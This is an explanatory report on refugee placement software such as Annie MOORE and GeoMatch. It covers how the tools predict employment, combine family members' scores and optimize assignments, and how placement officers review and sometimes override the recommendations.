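# Software that recommends where refugees are resettled, and the officers who decide

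## Who decides where a refugee will live, and why was software brought in?

Refugee placement software recommends where in a host country a refugee family should live. The program learns from records of earlier arrivals, estimates the adults' job prospects in each available place, and shows its recommendation to an official, who can accept it or choose somewhere else. Most of the practical experience with this software comes from two tools, Annie MOORE and GeoMatch. HIAS, an American nonprofit that resettles refugees, began using Annie MOORE in 2018. The Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, developed GeoMatch, which the Swiss government tested on about 2,000 cases between 2020 and 2023.

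Placement, the assignment of a family to a region, town or local office, is separate from admission. A person who asks for protection after reaching a country goes through an asylum procedure, which ends in a grant or a refusal. A refugee still living in a first country of refuge may instead go through selection for resettlement, in which another government agrees to take that person in. Neither tool is used in those decisions. The American agencies place people the government has already selected. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swiss test, which included only people who had come through the asylum system and already held refugee status or subsidiary protection, a lesser form of protection, before anyone chose a canton for them.

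Officials place refugees by case, meaning a person or family who go to one place together. Most cases in the Swiss trial were people on their own. A case is tied if a relative, a medical need or a legal rule already fixes its destination. Officials have a real choice only in free cases, which have no such tie. About 30 percent of refugees coming to the United States had no existing ties there, according to *How Can New AI Tools Improve Integration and Resettlement Outcomes for Migrants*, a feature from Stanford Impact Labs, which helped to fund GeoMatch. In Switzerland, free cases made up about 33 percent of cantonal allocations among adults in the fast-track asylum procedure during the trial years. The two figures describe different populations, but in both countries the tools apply to roughly a third of the people.

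Placement officers decide where a refugee will live. In the United States they work for resettlement agencies, and in Switzerland they work for the State Secretariat for Migration (SEM), the federal asylum authority. Journalists and the people who build the software often call them caseworkers, a word also used for the local workers who help families after they arrive.

### Placement before the software

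Most governments don't let refugees choose where to settle. Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2020), in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*, attribute this to a fear that free choice would spread refugees very unevenly and create ethnic enclaves. Most countries instead assign refugees by local capacity or a fixed distribution key. The officer's job differs considerably between the American, Swiss and Dutch procedures.

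In the United States, the State Department contracted with national nonprofit agencies, nine of them in 2020. Each agency had a network of local offices or affiliates, and its placement officers decided which community would receive each case. The Immigration Policy Lab met nine of the agencies in 2016 and learned that, for people without ties, staff relied largely on their own experience and some qualitative evidence.

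The OECD's *Annie™ MOORE (Matching for Outcome Optimization and Refugee Empowerment)* lists language, nationality, health and family makeup among the factors an officer at HIAS had to weigh. A family that speaks only Arabic, for example, needs a local office with Arabic-speaking staff. The community also needs housing and places in training programs, and the agency has to stay under a government-approved annual quota for each location. Officers worked through cases one after another with only a partial view of the other families and openings. The OECD page, a 2020 entry in a catalogue of public-sector innovations, reads largely as the tool's developers describing their own work. By their count, around 20 percent of families ended up in communities that could not give them proper support services.

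The Office of Refugee Resettlement, in the health department, has since taken over the grants and contracts for initial resettlement from the State Department, under a presidential determination reproduced by the American Presidency Project. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump transfers grant-making authority for initial resettlement grants and contracts* dates the transfer to September 30, 2025. New arrivals have been eligible for the office's own Program of Initial Resettlement since January 1, 2026, according to Switchboard's *Understanding the Program of Initial Resettlement*. The lower levels of the system look much the same. Rowley (2026), in *U.S. Says Help Is on the Way for South African Refugees*, describes national nonprofits passing federal money to regional offices. She also reports that some of those offices failed the people they were supposed to help, and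 that some refugees spent weeks in motels. Any forecast of a family's job prospects in a city assumes that the local office does its work.

The SEM assigns asylum cases to the 26 Swiss cantons mostly by formula. Each canton's share is roughly proportional to its population, so of every 1,000 placements, Zurich receives 179 and Appenzell Innerrhoden two. Several nationality groups must also each be spread over the cantons in the same proportions, which prevents an officer from sending most Afghans to the canton where Afghans do best. Officers work from a central register and never meet the applicant. The applicant's wishes don't count, apart from narrow legal exceptions for reasons such as close family ties and health needs.

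For a free case, officers have a list of cantons with open slots and little reason to prefer one over another. To compare GeoMatch with the existing procedure, Bansak and colleagues simulated that procedure by having a computer pick a canton at random from the feasible slots.

In the Netherlands, the Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers (COA) decides where to place refugees in local communities. It also provides reception and guidance during the asylum process. In the Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch*, Sjef van Grinsven, who led COA's project on using AI for placement, calls placement one of the most important parts of the agency's mandate. By 2020, Dutch officials had begun to ask refugee families in interviews where they would like to live, but they recorded the answers as loose notes rather than as rankings that a program could use.

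At HIAS, the software took over part of a judgment that experienced people had been making with too little data and time. In Switzerland, it replaced nearly random assignment. An improvement over the Swiss system therefore doesn't show how much software would add to the work of an experienced American officer.

### Why the first place matters

Bad placements matter in Switzerland because few refugees soon move elsewhere. The law restricts moves between cantons, and only 5.4 percent of the trial cases that received the ordinary, random recommendation left their first canton within three years. An officer's choice can therefore determine which labour market a refugee faces for years.

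The near-lottery has given researchers what economists call a quasi-experiment for studying whether a place helps its newcomers. This is usually hard to measure because people who choose a booming city differ from people who don't. But if officials distribute people by quota, without meeting them, those sent to one canton should resemble those sent to another, and researchers can reasonably attribute later differences in employment to the place.

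Bansak and colleagues cite two Swiss findings that show how much the effects of placement vary. Studies by Auer and by Schmid compared refugees placed on either side of the border between German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland. For the minority who arrived speaking German or French, placement on the side that spoke their language more than doubled employment over the first five years. Martén, Hainmueller and Hangartner found that assignment to a canton with a 10 percent larger network of people from the same country raised the probability of having a job three years after arrival by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly 2 percent of the starting level. This effect is small for any plausible change in the size of the network.

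Employment is a natural concern. According to a study that the same paper cites, refugees across twenty European countries are about 12 percent less likely to have work than otherwise comparable migrants, and the gap lasts ten to fifteen years.

Matching software is useful only if places differ in whom they suit. If some cantons were better for everybody, fixed quotas would still require somebody to fill the slots in the worse ones, and reshuffling people wouldn't improve the overall result. In an invented example, two families are to be placed in two towns with one opening each. The first family has a 40 percent chance of finding work in town A and 30 percent in town B. The second has a 35 percent chance in A and 10 percent in B. An officer who considers the first family on its own will send it to A, which leaves B for the second, and the expected number of families in work is 0.5. The reverse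 assignment raises that to 0.65, although it leaves the first family worse off. Anyone can see this with two families, but nobody can work out the best assignment by hand for hundreds of families and dozens of places, with many rules about who can go where.

Switzerland's nationality rule prevents the software from sending more members of a group to the cantons where that group tends to fare better. The software therefore can't make full use of the effects of language and compatriots, the two with the best evidence behind them.

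### How the tools came in

The American agencies tracked whether the refugees they had placed found jobs, and the government had collected such data for decades, but hardly anyone used it to decide where the next family should go. The 2016 meeting with the Immigration Policy Lab focused on this unused data and led to GeoMatch. Kirk Bansak and co-workers published the underlying method in the journal *Science* in 2018. It uses past records to predict each family's employment at each location, then assigns families so that total predicted employment is as high as the capacities and rules allow.

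A separate academic team built Annie MOORE with HIAS, which began using it in May 2018. Sources disagree about which team came first. The OECD entry describes Annie MOORE as the first software of its kind, while Acharya and colleagues, two of whom worked on GeoMatch, describe it as an implementation of the method in the *Science* paper.

Better job prospects were the main stated reason for adopting the tools, but reducing paperwork probably mattered a lot to the agencies too. The developers of Annie MOORE say that it cut the share of families placed in communities without the right services from that 20 percent to nearly zero. Stanford Impact Labs reports that GeoMatch cut some placement work from as long as eight hours to 30 minutes. Both figures come from people with a stake in the tools, but they are easier to believe than a forecast of employment gains, because computers are good at tasks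 like checking whether an office has an Arabic speaker.

The deployments since then look like this:

| Country | User and tool | Start | Evidence of later use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | HIAS, Annie MOORE | May 2018 | Weekly use, as of September 2020 | OECD |
| Switzerland | SEM, GeoMatch | January 2020 | Trial placements up to June 30, 2023 | Bansak and colleagues |
| United States | Global Refuge, GeoMatch | 2023 | Recommendations for over 1,600 refugees, date of count not given | Global Compact on Refugees |
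| Netherlands | COA, GeoMatch | Date not given | Planned at first; among the countries with pilots by September 2026 | Global Compact on Refugees; Bansak and colleagues |
| Canada | Version of GeoMatch for economic migrants | Date not given | Among the countries with pilots by September 2026 | Stanford Impact Labs; Bansak and colleagues |

Global Refuge was called Lutheran Immigration and Refugee Service when it adopted GeoMatch. Unlike the others, the Canadian project planned to let migrants enter what they want from a community directly, without a placement officer. The Swiss deployment is the only one in the table with results from a completed randomized trial, which found a modest rise in employment.

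### What is running now

None of this evidence shows that a placement officer anywhere is using either tool today. The Swiss records stop with the trial data in June 2023, and GeoMatch may or may not have been used there after that. The accounts of Global Refuge are in the present tense but undated, and the evidence for HIAS is six years old. Current use in the United States is even harder to establish because the refugee program both agencies depended on is largely gone.

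American admissions had swung widely even before that. HIAS adopted Annie MOORE in fiscal year 2018, when the country admitted 22,676 refugees, down from 84,994 two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center's *Refugee admissions to the U.S. are dropping sharply in Trump’s second term* (2026). The developers acknowledged at the time that the cuts left them few placements to recommend. Admissions recovered to 100,034 in fiscal 2024, by which time Global Refuge had GeoMatch, then fell to 38,102 in fiscal 2025.

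President Trump suspended the refugee admissions program in January 2025, according to Forum Together's *Reshaping Refuge*. He set a ceiling of 7,500 refugees for fiscal 2026. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Determination on Refugee Admissions for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), reserved the places primarily for Afrikaners, the white South African minority descended mainly from Dutch, German and French settlers. It also kept the general suspension in force, except where the Secretaries of State and Homeland Security jointly found that an admission was in the national interest. In May 2026 Trump raised the ceiling to 17,500, citing an emergency in South Africa. South Africa's government rejects the claim that Afrikaners face persecution.

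By the end of September, 16,292 people had arrived (State Department, *Refugee Arrivals by State and Nationality*), about a sixth of the number two years before. All but five were South African (Walker, 2026, *Almost every refugee Trump admitted in 2026 came from one country*). The ceiling for fiscal 2027 is again 17,500 (Khaama Press, *Trump Sets US Refugee Cap at 17,500, Prioritizing White South Africans*), and the administration told Congress that it expects mostly white South Africans (Santana and Kim, 2026, *Trump administration tells Congress it will admit 17,500 South African refugees*). In October, the first month of that fiscal year, 1,309 refugees arrived.

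The tools now face a different refugee population as well as fewer cases. If the old share of free cases still held, about 4,900 people a year would need a placement decision, against 30,000 in fiscal 2024, but that share describes earlier refugees and is not a reliable guide. The change is a bigger problem for the models, which are trained on records of people whom agencies placed in the past. From fiscal 2016 to 2024, the largest group of those people came every year from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with Syrians, Afghans and Burmese also prominent. Before fiscal 2025, the United States had never admitted more than one or two South African refugees in a year, so a model trained on the older records would have practically no examples to draw on when recommending where to place them.

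## What does the software know about a family, and what does it do with each fact?

A placement tool can use a fact about a family as a constraint, a predictor, or both. A constraint removes places from the list. If a family is large, for example, the tool removes any place whose office can't support large families, however many jobs the town has. A predictor raises or lowers the family's predicted employment score in each place without removing any. Some facts that seem obviously relevant, such as a person's previous occupation, often have no effect.

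The software always recommends a place, not a particular job or home. Annie MOORE recommends one of HIAS's local offices (there were 20 when its developers described it), the Swiss version of GeoMatch recommends one of 26 cantons, and the Dutch version recommends one of 35 labour market regions. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026), a critical study based on documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests, says the Dutch government uses GeoMatch to automate "employment search and matching". The program recommends only a region, though that wording could suggest that it finds people jobs. Refugees still have to find work and housing after they arrive, usually with local help.

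Omar and Rima are an invented Syrian couple bound for the United States, where HIAS will place them. Omar is 41, finished secondary school, worked as an electrician and has diabetes. Rima is 36, has a university degree and taught chemistry. They speak Arabic but no English. They have four children, one of whom uses a wheelchair. In this example, HIAS has only five offices, A to E.

Annie MOORE has the fullest public description of its data. *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (Trapp, Teytelboym and colleagues, 2018) lists every field that the developers obtained from HIAS for refugees who arrived between 2010 and 2017. The five developers later published a journal version under the same title (Ahani, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), which has more on how the rules work.

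### Family ties

Annie MOORE's developers estimated job prospects using only data on refugees without relatives in the United States, known as free cases. Relatives help newcomers in ways that free cases can't count on, so including refugees with relatives would have made some places look better for free cases than they are.

If staff mark two cases as belonging together, such as those of two adult siblings, Annie MOORE must send both to the same office. When Global Refuge launched GeoMatch, it used the tool only for people without ties in the United States. Swiss officers screened out cases with binding family ties before entering anything into the tool. Omar and Rima have no relatives in the country, so all five offices remain open to them.

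### Language and nationality

Annie MOORE uses language as both a constraint and a predictor, but in much more detail as a constraint. HIAS's records include 133 languages, with separate levels for reading, speaking and writing. The program rules out any office that can't support the family's language and nationality. Office A has no Arabic speaker, so Omar and Rima can't go there.

For the employment score, the developers reduced the language information to whether a person speaks English and how many languages they speak. They also grouped 33 nationalities into Africa, the Middle East, Asia and "other". A Syrian and an Iraqi therefore have the same value for nationality in the predictive model, even though an office may be able to support one and not the other.

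Ahani and colleagues counted 38 breaches of these rules in the placements HIAS staff made by hand in 2017, equal to about 12 percent of cases, and 26 of them concerned language. That share is well below the roughly 20 percent of poorly served families in the OECD entry, though the two figures may count different things. A program that maximized employment and ignored the rules would break them more often than the staff did, for around a quarter of refugees. In the developers' backtest, an estimate from past records, enforcing the rules lowered the predicted employment gain only slightly, from about 35 to 32 percent, and left three cases for staff to place by hand.

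The Swiss version has no language constraint. It uses native language and nationality as predictors, and nationality also determines which quota a person counts against. The trial had separate quotas for Afghans, Turks and everyone else. The Swiss register doesn't record how well a refugee speaks German, French or Italian, so an Arabic speaker who is fluent in French gets the same scores as one who speaks none, if their other details match. This is probably the most serious gap in the Swiss data, because a shared language helps so much in finding work.

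### Family size and housing

Annie MOORE has two yes-or-no rules about the family's makeup, which cover whether an office can support a large family and whether it can support a single parent. The program also counts capacity in people rather than cases, so Omar and Rima's family uses six places. Office B can't take large families and office C has only four places left, which leaves D and E.

In two of the tools, housing can stop a family from going to a town, but neither tool assigns a specific apartment. Trapp and colleagues write that an agency using their tool could also enter available housing, school seats or places in English classes as services, each with a limit per office. The Immigration Policy Lab describes a similar arrangement for the American version of GeoMatch, in which some locations may have no housing for large families. The Swiss version has no housing field.

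HIAS's RUTH tool is an exception because it matched Ukrainian refugees with particular American hosts, and facts that hardly affect the choice of a town can be decisive in choosing a host. For example, a host with one spare bedroom can't take a family of six, but a resettlement office can search a whole city for a large enough home.

Family size also affects the employment score. Annie MOORE's models use the size of the case, the number of children up to five, and whether the person is a single parent. In one of its two models, being a single parent raises a woman's score at some offices and lowers it at another. The Swiss version uses case size and marital status, although case size can't have improved its predictions much for most people, since the average adult in the trial belonged to a case of 1.3 people.

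### Health

The three best-documented tools each treat health differently. HIAS's records distinguish at least 31 types of medical condition and note how urgently a person needs treatment. Annie MOORE's employment score reduces the conditions to whether the person has any and how many, again up to five. It also uses a code for how quickly the agency has to process the case, which can reflect a medical emergency. More conditions lower the score, and the drop is larger at some offices than at others.

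But the program's four yes-or-no rules cover language, nationality, large families and single parents, not medical care. The developers hoped that a later version would pick up needs such as wheelchair access from free-text notes. In the published version, Omar's diabetes lowers his predicted chance of finding work, but it can't rule out a town without a suitable clinic. The child's wheelchair has no effect on either the list of offices or the adults' scores. Staff have to check both needs themselves. The developers say the time staff save on simpler cases lets them do these checks more carefully.

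The American version of GeoMatch uses health as a constraint, since some locations can't take refugees with certain medical needs. The Immigration Policy Lab's examples of predictors don't include health. In the lab's *Harnessing AI For Refugee Placement*, a case study of Global Refuge under its former name, a placement manager says checking unusual needs used to require consulting several sources. GeoMatch now shows that information on one screen.

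In Switzerland, the model uses no medical information, and officers place cases constrained by a medical need without the tool. This is the most cautious arrangement, and it avoids lowering someone's score because of an illness, but it depends on the officer noticing the need in time. Officers rejected the displayed recommendation in about 3 percent of cases, and their written reasons often mentioned a medical need or a family tie.

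### Age, education and work

Age counts most in Annie MOORE's employment score. In one of the two models, it accounts for 24 percent of the fields' total importance, which measures how much each field helps the model separate people who found work from people who didn't. The local office accounts for 18 percent, education for 6.5, gender for just under 6, and the number of medical conditions for a little over 5. Trapp and colleagues warn against reading these figures as direct measures of relevance, because many of the fields overlap.

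A field can also predict employment well without helping anyone choose a place, because it changes the ranking of places only if its effect differs between them. Suppose that being 41 rather than 25 lowers Omar's chance of a job by ten percentage points in every town. That is a large drop, but it doesn't change which town is best for him.

HIAS records nine levels of education, from kindergarten to graduate school, and the developers merged them into four groups. Only about 11 percent of the adults had a tertiary education. GeoMatch couldn't use education in Switzerland because the Swiss register has no field for it.

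Neither the HIAS list nor the Swiss register includes occupation or work history. The Immigration Policy Lab gives gender, country of origin and education as examples of what GeoMatch learns from, but doesn't mention occupation. Omar's years as an electrician and Rima's as a teacher don't affect the recommendations, which is surprising for tools meant to raise employment.

It's hard to say how much that matters. Bansak and colleagues describe occupation and work experience as known predictors of employment, but they also report that refugees in Switzerland worked mainly in restaurants, hotels and other face-to-face services, with sizable numbers in cleaning and construction. Omar's trade would probably help predict where he could find construction work, but Rima's teaching career may not help much to predict which canton will offer her a first job in a hotel kitchen.

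Suppose Annie MOORE gives Omar a 45 percent chance of a job at office D and 40 percent at E, and Rima 25 percent at D and 35 percent at E. The program adds the family members' scores, which gives 0.70 expected jobs at D and 0.75 at E. If no other families are competing for the places, it recommends E.

### The four versions compared

Global Refuge began using the American version of GeoMatch in April 2023, but that first version only simplified the placement work and balanced the number of cases between sites. The lab planned to add employment recommendations later. The lab lists education, country of origin and language as predictors in its description of the algorithm, but they may not have affected any of the early placements.

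The facts that the Dutch version uses are the hardest to determine. Its pilot began in 2021 and had reached a trial phase by 2025. Alajak and colleagues warn that it could discriminate by ethnicity, gender or marital status, which suggests that the model uses these facts or close substitutes for them. In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the tool may or may not use the fact.

| Fact | Annie MOORE | GeoMatch, United States | GeoMatch, Switzerland | GeoMatch, Netherlands |
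|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Predictor | Constraint | Not used; officers remove cases tied by medical need | Unconfirmed |
| Age | Predictor | Unconfirmed | Predictor | Unconfirmed |
| Gender | Predictor | Unconfirmed | Predictor | Probably a predictor |
| Marital status | Single parenthood is both | Unconfirmed | Predictor | Probably a predictor |
| Nationality | Both | Planned predictor | Both (constraint through quotas) | Probably a predictor, through ethnicity |
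| Language | Both | Constraint; planned predictor | Native language is a predictor | Unconfirmed |
| Education | Predictor | Planned predictor | Not used | Unconfirmed |
| Occupation and work history | Not used | Unconfirmed | Not used | Unconfirmed |
| Family size | Both | Constraint, through housing | Predictor | Unconfirmed |
| Family ties | Constraint | Tool covers only people without ties | Officers remove tied cases | Unconfirmed |
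| Housing | Possible capacity limit | Constraint | Not used | Unconfirmed |
| Arrival date | Sets the national job figures used as predictors | Unconfirmed | Predictor | Unconfirmed |

### What poor records do to a recommendation

The software can't distinguish between people who differ only in a field it doesn't record. If Omar and Rima had sought asylum in Switzerland and remained a free case, GeoMatch would have had their gender, age at arrival, marital status, case size, year and month of arrival, nationality and native language. Rima would have received the same score in every canton as a woman who matched her in all of these but had never been to school. Bansak and colleagues argue that a version with richer data could do better than the one they tested. That seems likely, although a new field would improve the matching only if its effect varied between cantons.

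Having too few past cases causes a similar problem for places. The developers of Annie MOORE trained their models on 2,486 refugees, and only seven of HIAS's 20 offices had received at least 200 of them. The developers made separate estimates for those seven and treated the other 13 as a single place. If D and E were both among the 13, Omar and Rima would each have the same employment score at both offices, and the small difference that favored E would disappear.

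Even with all its fields, the model can't predict very well who will find work. The developers tested it on refugees who arrived in 2017, counting a predicted chance above 50 percent as a forecast that the person would have a job. Their preferred model was wrong about 20 percent of these refugees, while assuming that nobody would find work would have been wrong about 32 percent. The model also missed more than half of the people who did find jobs. An officer can reasonably use such scores to compare places, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular person will find work.

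HIAS's data on past results show only whether a person had a job 90 days after arrival, not the pay, the type of work or whether the job lasted. A place that offers quick temporary work can therefore look better than one where people take longer to find a good job. The Swiss data are more informative because they record the share of months each person worked over three years. The researchers retrained the Swiss models about every quarter, but the most recent complete results still came from people placed three years earlier. The old records also didn't always identify free cases correctly, so the models were trained partly on data from people unlike those they were meant to help place.

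The damage from a wrong entry depends on how the tool uses the fact. If a clerk records Omar as 44 instead of 41, his scores will probably shift a little at every office. If someone forgets to record that office A has hired an Arabic speaker, the tool drops the office from the family's options, however well it would have suited them. An outdated entry can also send a family to an office whose only interpreter has left. Constraints depend on accurate records about places as well as families. Before GeoMatch, staff at Global Refuge kept the details of each site in paper binders, and someone had to replace the pages whenever an office added or dropped a language.

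Much of the information about families comes from the refugees themselves, who may overstate their schooling or keep an illness to themselves. Trapp and colleagues write that refugees who are asked where they want to live may hold back if they don't know who will see their answers or how officials will use them. The same could easily apply to questions about health.

An officer may know things that the structured fields leave out. At Global Refuge, for example, an officer might know that one site offers counseling for survivors of a particular kind of trauma. Swiss officers, who never meet the applicants, have less to add, but they can still read a file and find a relative or a medical need that someone missed. Omar and Rima's file includes a free-text note about their child's wheelchair. The HIAS officer reads it, calls office E and learns that the only apartments available for a family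 of six are on upper floors without an elevator. Office D has one on the ground floor. The officer overrides the recommendation and sends the family to D, where the predicted number of jobs is 0.05 lower.

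## How is a recommendation computed?

Annie MOORE and GeoMatch compute a recommendation in three steps. First, a statistical model estimates how well each adult would do in the job market in each place. The program then combines the estimates for all the adults in a case into one score per place. Finally, an optimizer considers many cases together and searches for the assignment of cases to places with the highest total score. Omar and Rima's recommendation was simple because no other family was competing for the openings at D and E. When families compete for openings, the software may recommend a place other than the one where a family scores highest.

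### Predicting employment in every place

The records show how each refugee did in only one place. If HIAS sent a man to office D, the agency knows whether he had a job there after 90 days, but nobody knows how he would have done at office E. The models estimate that from the results of similar people who went to E.

GeoMatch has a separate model for each place. In the American data that Acharya and colleagues describe, the program takes the refugees who went to one location in the past, estimates how their characteristics relate to employment there, and scores every new arrival as if they were all going there. It repeats this for each location and produces a table with a row for each refugee and a column for each place, so a refugee in Switzerland has 26 scores. A Swiss score is the predicted share of months in work over three years, while Annie MOORE's is the chance of having a job at 90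 days.

GeoMatch's models are gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts people by a few yes-or-no conditions, such as being under 30 or speaking Arabic, and gives everyone in the same final group the same prediction. One small tree predicts poorly, so boosting adds a second tree to predict the first one's errors, a third to predict the errors that remain, and so on, with each tree making only a small correction. The model can pick up combined effects that nobody specified in advance, such as age mattering more for single people than for married ones. With too many trees, though, it starts to fit chance patterns in the old records, so the developers set the number and size of the trees by cross-validation. They repeatedly hide part of the training records, fit the model to the rest, and check its predictions against the hidden part.

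For Annie MOORE, Trapp and colleagues compared boosted trees with several versions of logistic regression. Logistic regression puts a weight on each of a person's characteristics, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. One version had separate weights for each office. Those were a lot of weights to estimate from 2,486 people, so another version added a penalty called LASSO, which pulls the weights toward zero. The table gives the share of people for whom each model's forecast was wrong.

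| Model | Wrong on the training records | Wrong on 2017 arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Assume nobody finds work | 25.9% | 31.9% |
| Logistic regression, same weights everywhere | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Logistic regression, separate weights by office | 17.7% | 28.1% |
| Separate weights with the LASSO penalty | 15.9% | 20.1% |
| Boosted trees | 12.9% | 20.9% |

Giving each office its own weights made the model much more accurate on the old records but less accurate on new people, because the weights partly fit chance patterns in the old records. The penalty fixed most of this overfitting. The 2017 group had only 498 people, so the gap between LASSO and boosted trees amounts to about four people.

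The developers used LASSO to estimate the gains from matching, mainly because its probabilities summed to nearly the number of people who found work. In 2017, 159 people found work. LASSO's probabilities summed to about 158, and the boosted trees' to 143. The two models led to very similar placements.

None of these error rates measures how well the models compare places for the same person, which is what placement requires. The models are tested on each refugee only in the town where he or she actually went. If American officers regularly sent people with useful contacts or skills to office D, and didn't record the reason in a field the model uses, the model would overestimate D's effect on their success. This is less of a problem in Switzerland, where free cases were placed almost at random.

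### From two adults to one case

A family goes to one place, so the program has to combine its members' scores. Annie MOORE adds them up. The Swiss version takes the mean of the adults' scores, as the SEM requested. An agency could also use the chance that at least one adult finds work.

For Omar and Rima, all three rules favor office E. Their chances of working are 0.45 and 0.25 at D, and 0.40 and 0.35 at E. The sum is therefore 0.70 at D and 0.75 at E, and the mean is 0.35 at D and 0.375 at E. The chance that at least one of them works is one minus the product of their chances of not working, which is 1 − (0.55 × 0.75), or about 0.59, at D and 1 − (0.60 × 0.65), or 0.61, at E.

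The rules can also lead to different recommendations. For example, a couple might have chances of finding work of 0.70 and 0.05 in one town and 0.40 each in another. The mean is 0.375 in the first town and 0.40 in the second, so a program using the mean recommends the second. But the chance that at least one of them works is about 0.72 in the first town and 0.64 in the second. An agency that mainly wants every household to have a wage would choose the first town, even though one partner will almost certainly stay out of work there, while an agency that wants as many people as possible in work would choose the second.

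The calculation also assumes that one partner's chance doesn't depend on the other's. That is doubtful for a couple who have to share childcare, or who would both apply to the same local employer.

Summing family members' scores ranks the offices in the same order for a single family as averaging them, but the choice between them can change which family gets a contested opening. Suppose an office can take either a single man, whose score there is 0.15 higher than at his next-best office, or a couple, who would each gain 0.10. The couple get the opening if scores are summed, because they gain 0.20 together, but the man gets it if scores are averaged, because the couple's mean gain is only 0.10.

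The choice of rule made little difference in the Swiss trial. Bansak and colleagues analyzed 2,000 cases with 2,156 adults, so at most 156 cases had more than one adult. The choice matters more at HIAS, where the 329 cases in the 2017 test included 498 people of working age. Trapp and colleagues also tried counting only the family member with the best chance of a job, and report that this rule and several others still gave reasonable predicted gains.

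### Choosing places for everyone at once

The optimizer looks for the assignment that maximizes

Σᵢ Σₗ v(i,l) · x(i,l)

Here i stands for a case and l for a place. The value v(i,l) is the predicted employment score of case i at place l. The decision x(i,l) equals 1 if the program sends case i to place l and 0 if it doesn't, so a score counts toward the total only if the case goes to that place. The two Σ signs mean that the program adds up the results over all cases and all places. The assignment has to satisfy three rules:

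- Σₗ x(i,l) ≤ 1 for every case i. The program places each case at most once. It may leave a case for staff to place by hand.
- Σᵢ s(i) · x(i,l) ≤ c(l) for every place l. Here s(i) is the number of people in case i and c(l) is the number of people place l can take.
- x(i,l) ≤ a(i,l) for every case and place. The value a(i,l) is 1 if the place can support the case and 0 if it can't, for example because the office has no Arabic speaker.

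Annie MOORE's full version can also apply the capacity rule to services, and can set minimums as well as maximums. In a backtest without a minimum, the program sent many single people to just three offices with good job prospects and much larger families to other offices. The developers thought an agency might reject this, so they tried requiring the average case at every office to have at least 2.5 people. This reduced the predicted employment gain from about 32 to 22 percent. A minimum of three was too strict because the average case that year had only 2.55 people. The program either left dozens of cases unplaced or found no valid assignment.

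An ordinary laptop took less than 30 seconds to set up and solve each version of the problem for a full year of HIAS arrivals.

An invented example shows what the optimizer does. There are two families, each of which takes one opening, and two places, X and Y, with one opening each.

| | Place X | Place Y |
|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Family 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

As with the two towns earlier, both families would do better at X. Sending family 1 to X and family 2 to Y gives a total of 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60, while the reverse gives 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. The optimizer therefore sends family 1 to Y, even though family 1 scores higher at X than family 2 does. Family 1 loses only 0.05 by going to Y, while family 2 would lose 0.30. The assignment depends on these differences between places rather than on how employable a family is overall.

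This makes a single recommendation hard to judge. An officer who looks only at family 1 will see that the software recommended the place where the family scores lower. An error, such as a wrong capacity entered for X, could have produced the same recommendation. To tell whether there was an error, the officer would need to know which other families are waiting, how they score, and how many openings remain. Overriding the recommendation and sending family 1 to X would raise its score by 0.05 but lower family 2's by 0.30, and family 1's file doesn't show that loss.

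The optimizer can also recommend a poor assignment because the scores are wrong. Suppose family 1's true chance of work at Y is 0.10 instead of 0.45. The recommended assignment then gives a total of 0.50, less than the 0.60 from the simpler choice. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (2024) argues that such errors can leave whole groups of refugees with fewer jobs than under the agency's earlier practice. It proposes adjusting the predictions as little as possible until the resulting matching would have done at least as well as the earlier practice did for a group whose results the agency already knows. Tests on synthetic refugee data suggest that this makes harmful placements less likely, but they are weaker evidence than a test in an agency would be.

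An optimizer favors high scores, and some scores are high only because the model has overestimated them, so errors don't simply cancel out. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) uses simulated refugee matching as one of its case studies. Trapp and colleagues checked how sensitive their results were by redrawing the scores from the model's range of uncertainty, and the average employment total stayed within 2 percent in almost all scenarios. This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because scores redrawn around the original estimates will tend to average out near those estimates, whether or not the estimates were right.

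### Saving places for people who haven't arrived

The example assumed that both families were waiting at the same time, but refugees arrive throughout the year. HIAS placed them in batches, mostly after weekly meetings between the agencies, and Swiss officers place each case before they know who will come next. Once a family takes a good opening, later families can't have it.

HIAS originally used Annie MOORE to find the best assignment for each week's batch, without considering later arrivals. Computer scientists call this a greedy method. If family 1 arrives this week and family 2 next week, a greedy program assigns family 1 to X because 0.50 is more than 0.45. Family 2 then has to go to Y, and the total is 0.60 again.

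*Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in HIAS's data. Many cases had their highest score at the same office, but some would gain far more than others by going there. A greedy program fills that office early in the year, partly with people who would have done almost as well elsewhere. The researchers measured each office's remaining capacity, weighted by its value. By the time half of the year's refugees had arrived, the greedy method had only 22 percent of this weighted capacity left in fiscal 2016 and 17 percent in 2019. Refugees in the first quarter of arrivals got better placements than under any other method and those in the second half got worse ones, so a family's prospects depended partly on whether it arrived in autumn or the following summer.

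The alternative that Ahani and colleagues built into Annie MOORE uses two-stage stochastic programming. The first stage is the placement the agency has to make now. The second is the best use of whatever openings remain, averaged over many possible futures. In practice, the method puts a price on each opening, measured in the same units as the employment scores, and sends case i to the place with the highest value of

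v(i,l) − s(i) · p(l)

The term p(l) is the expected loss to later arrivals if place l has one fewer opening. A family of six takes six openings, so the calculation counts p(l) six times.

In the example, suppose the price is 0.20 at X and zero at Y. Family 1's score at X falls from 0.50 to 0.30, which is less than its 0.45 at Y, so it goes to Y. When family 2 arrives, its score at X falls from 0.40 to 0.20, still more than its 0.10 at Y, so it goes to X. Their original scores at these locations total 0.85, the same as if the program had placed both families at once.

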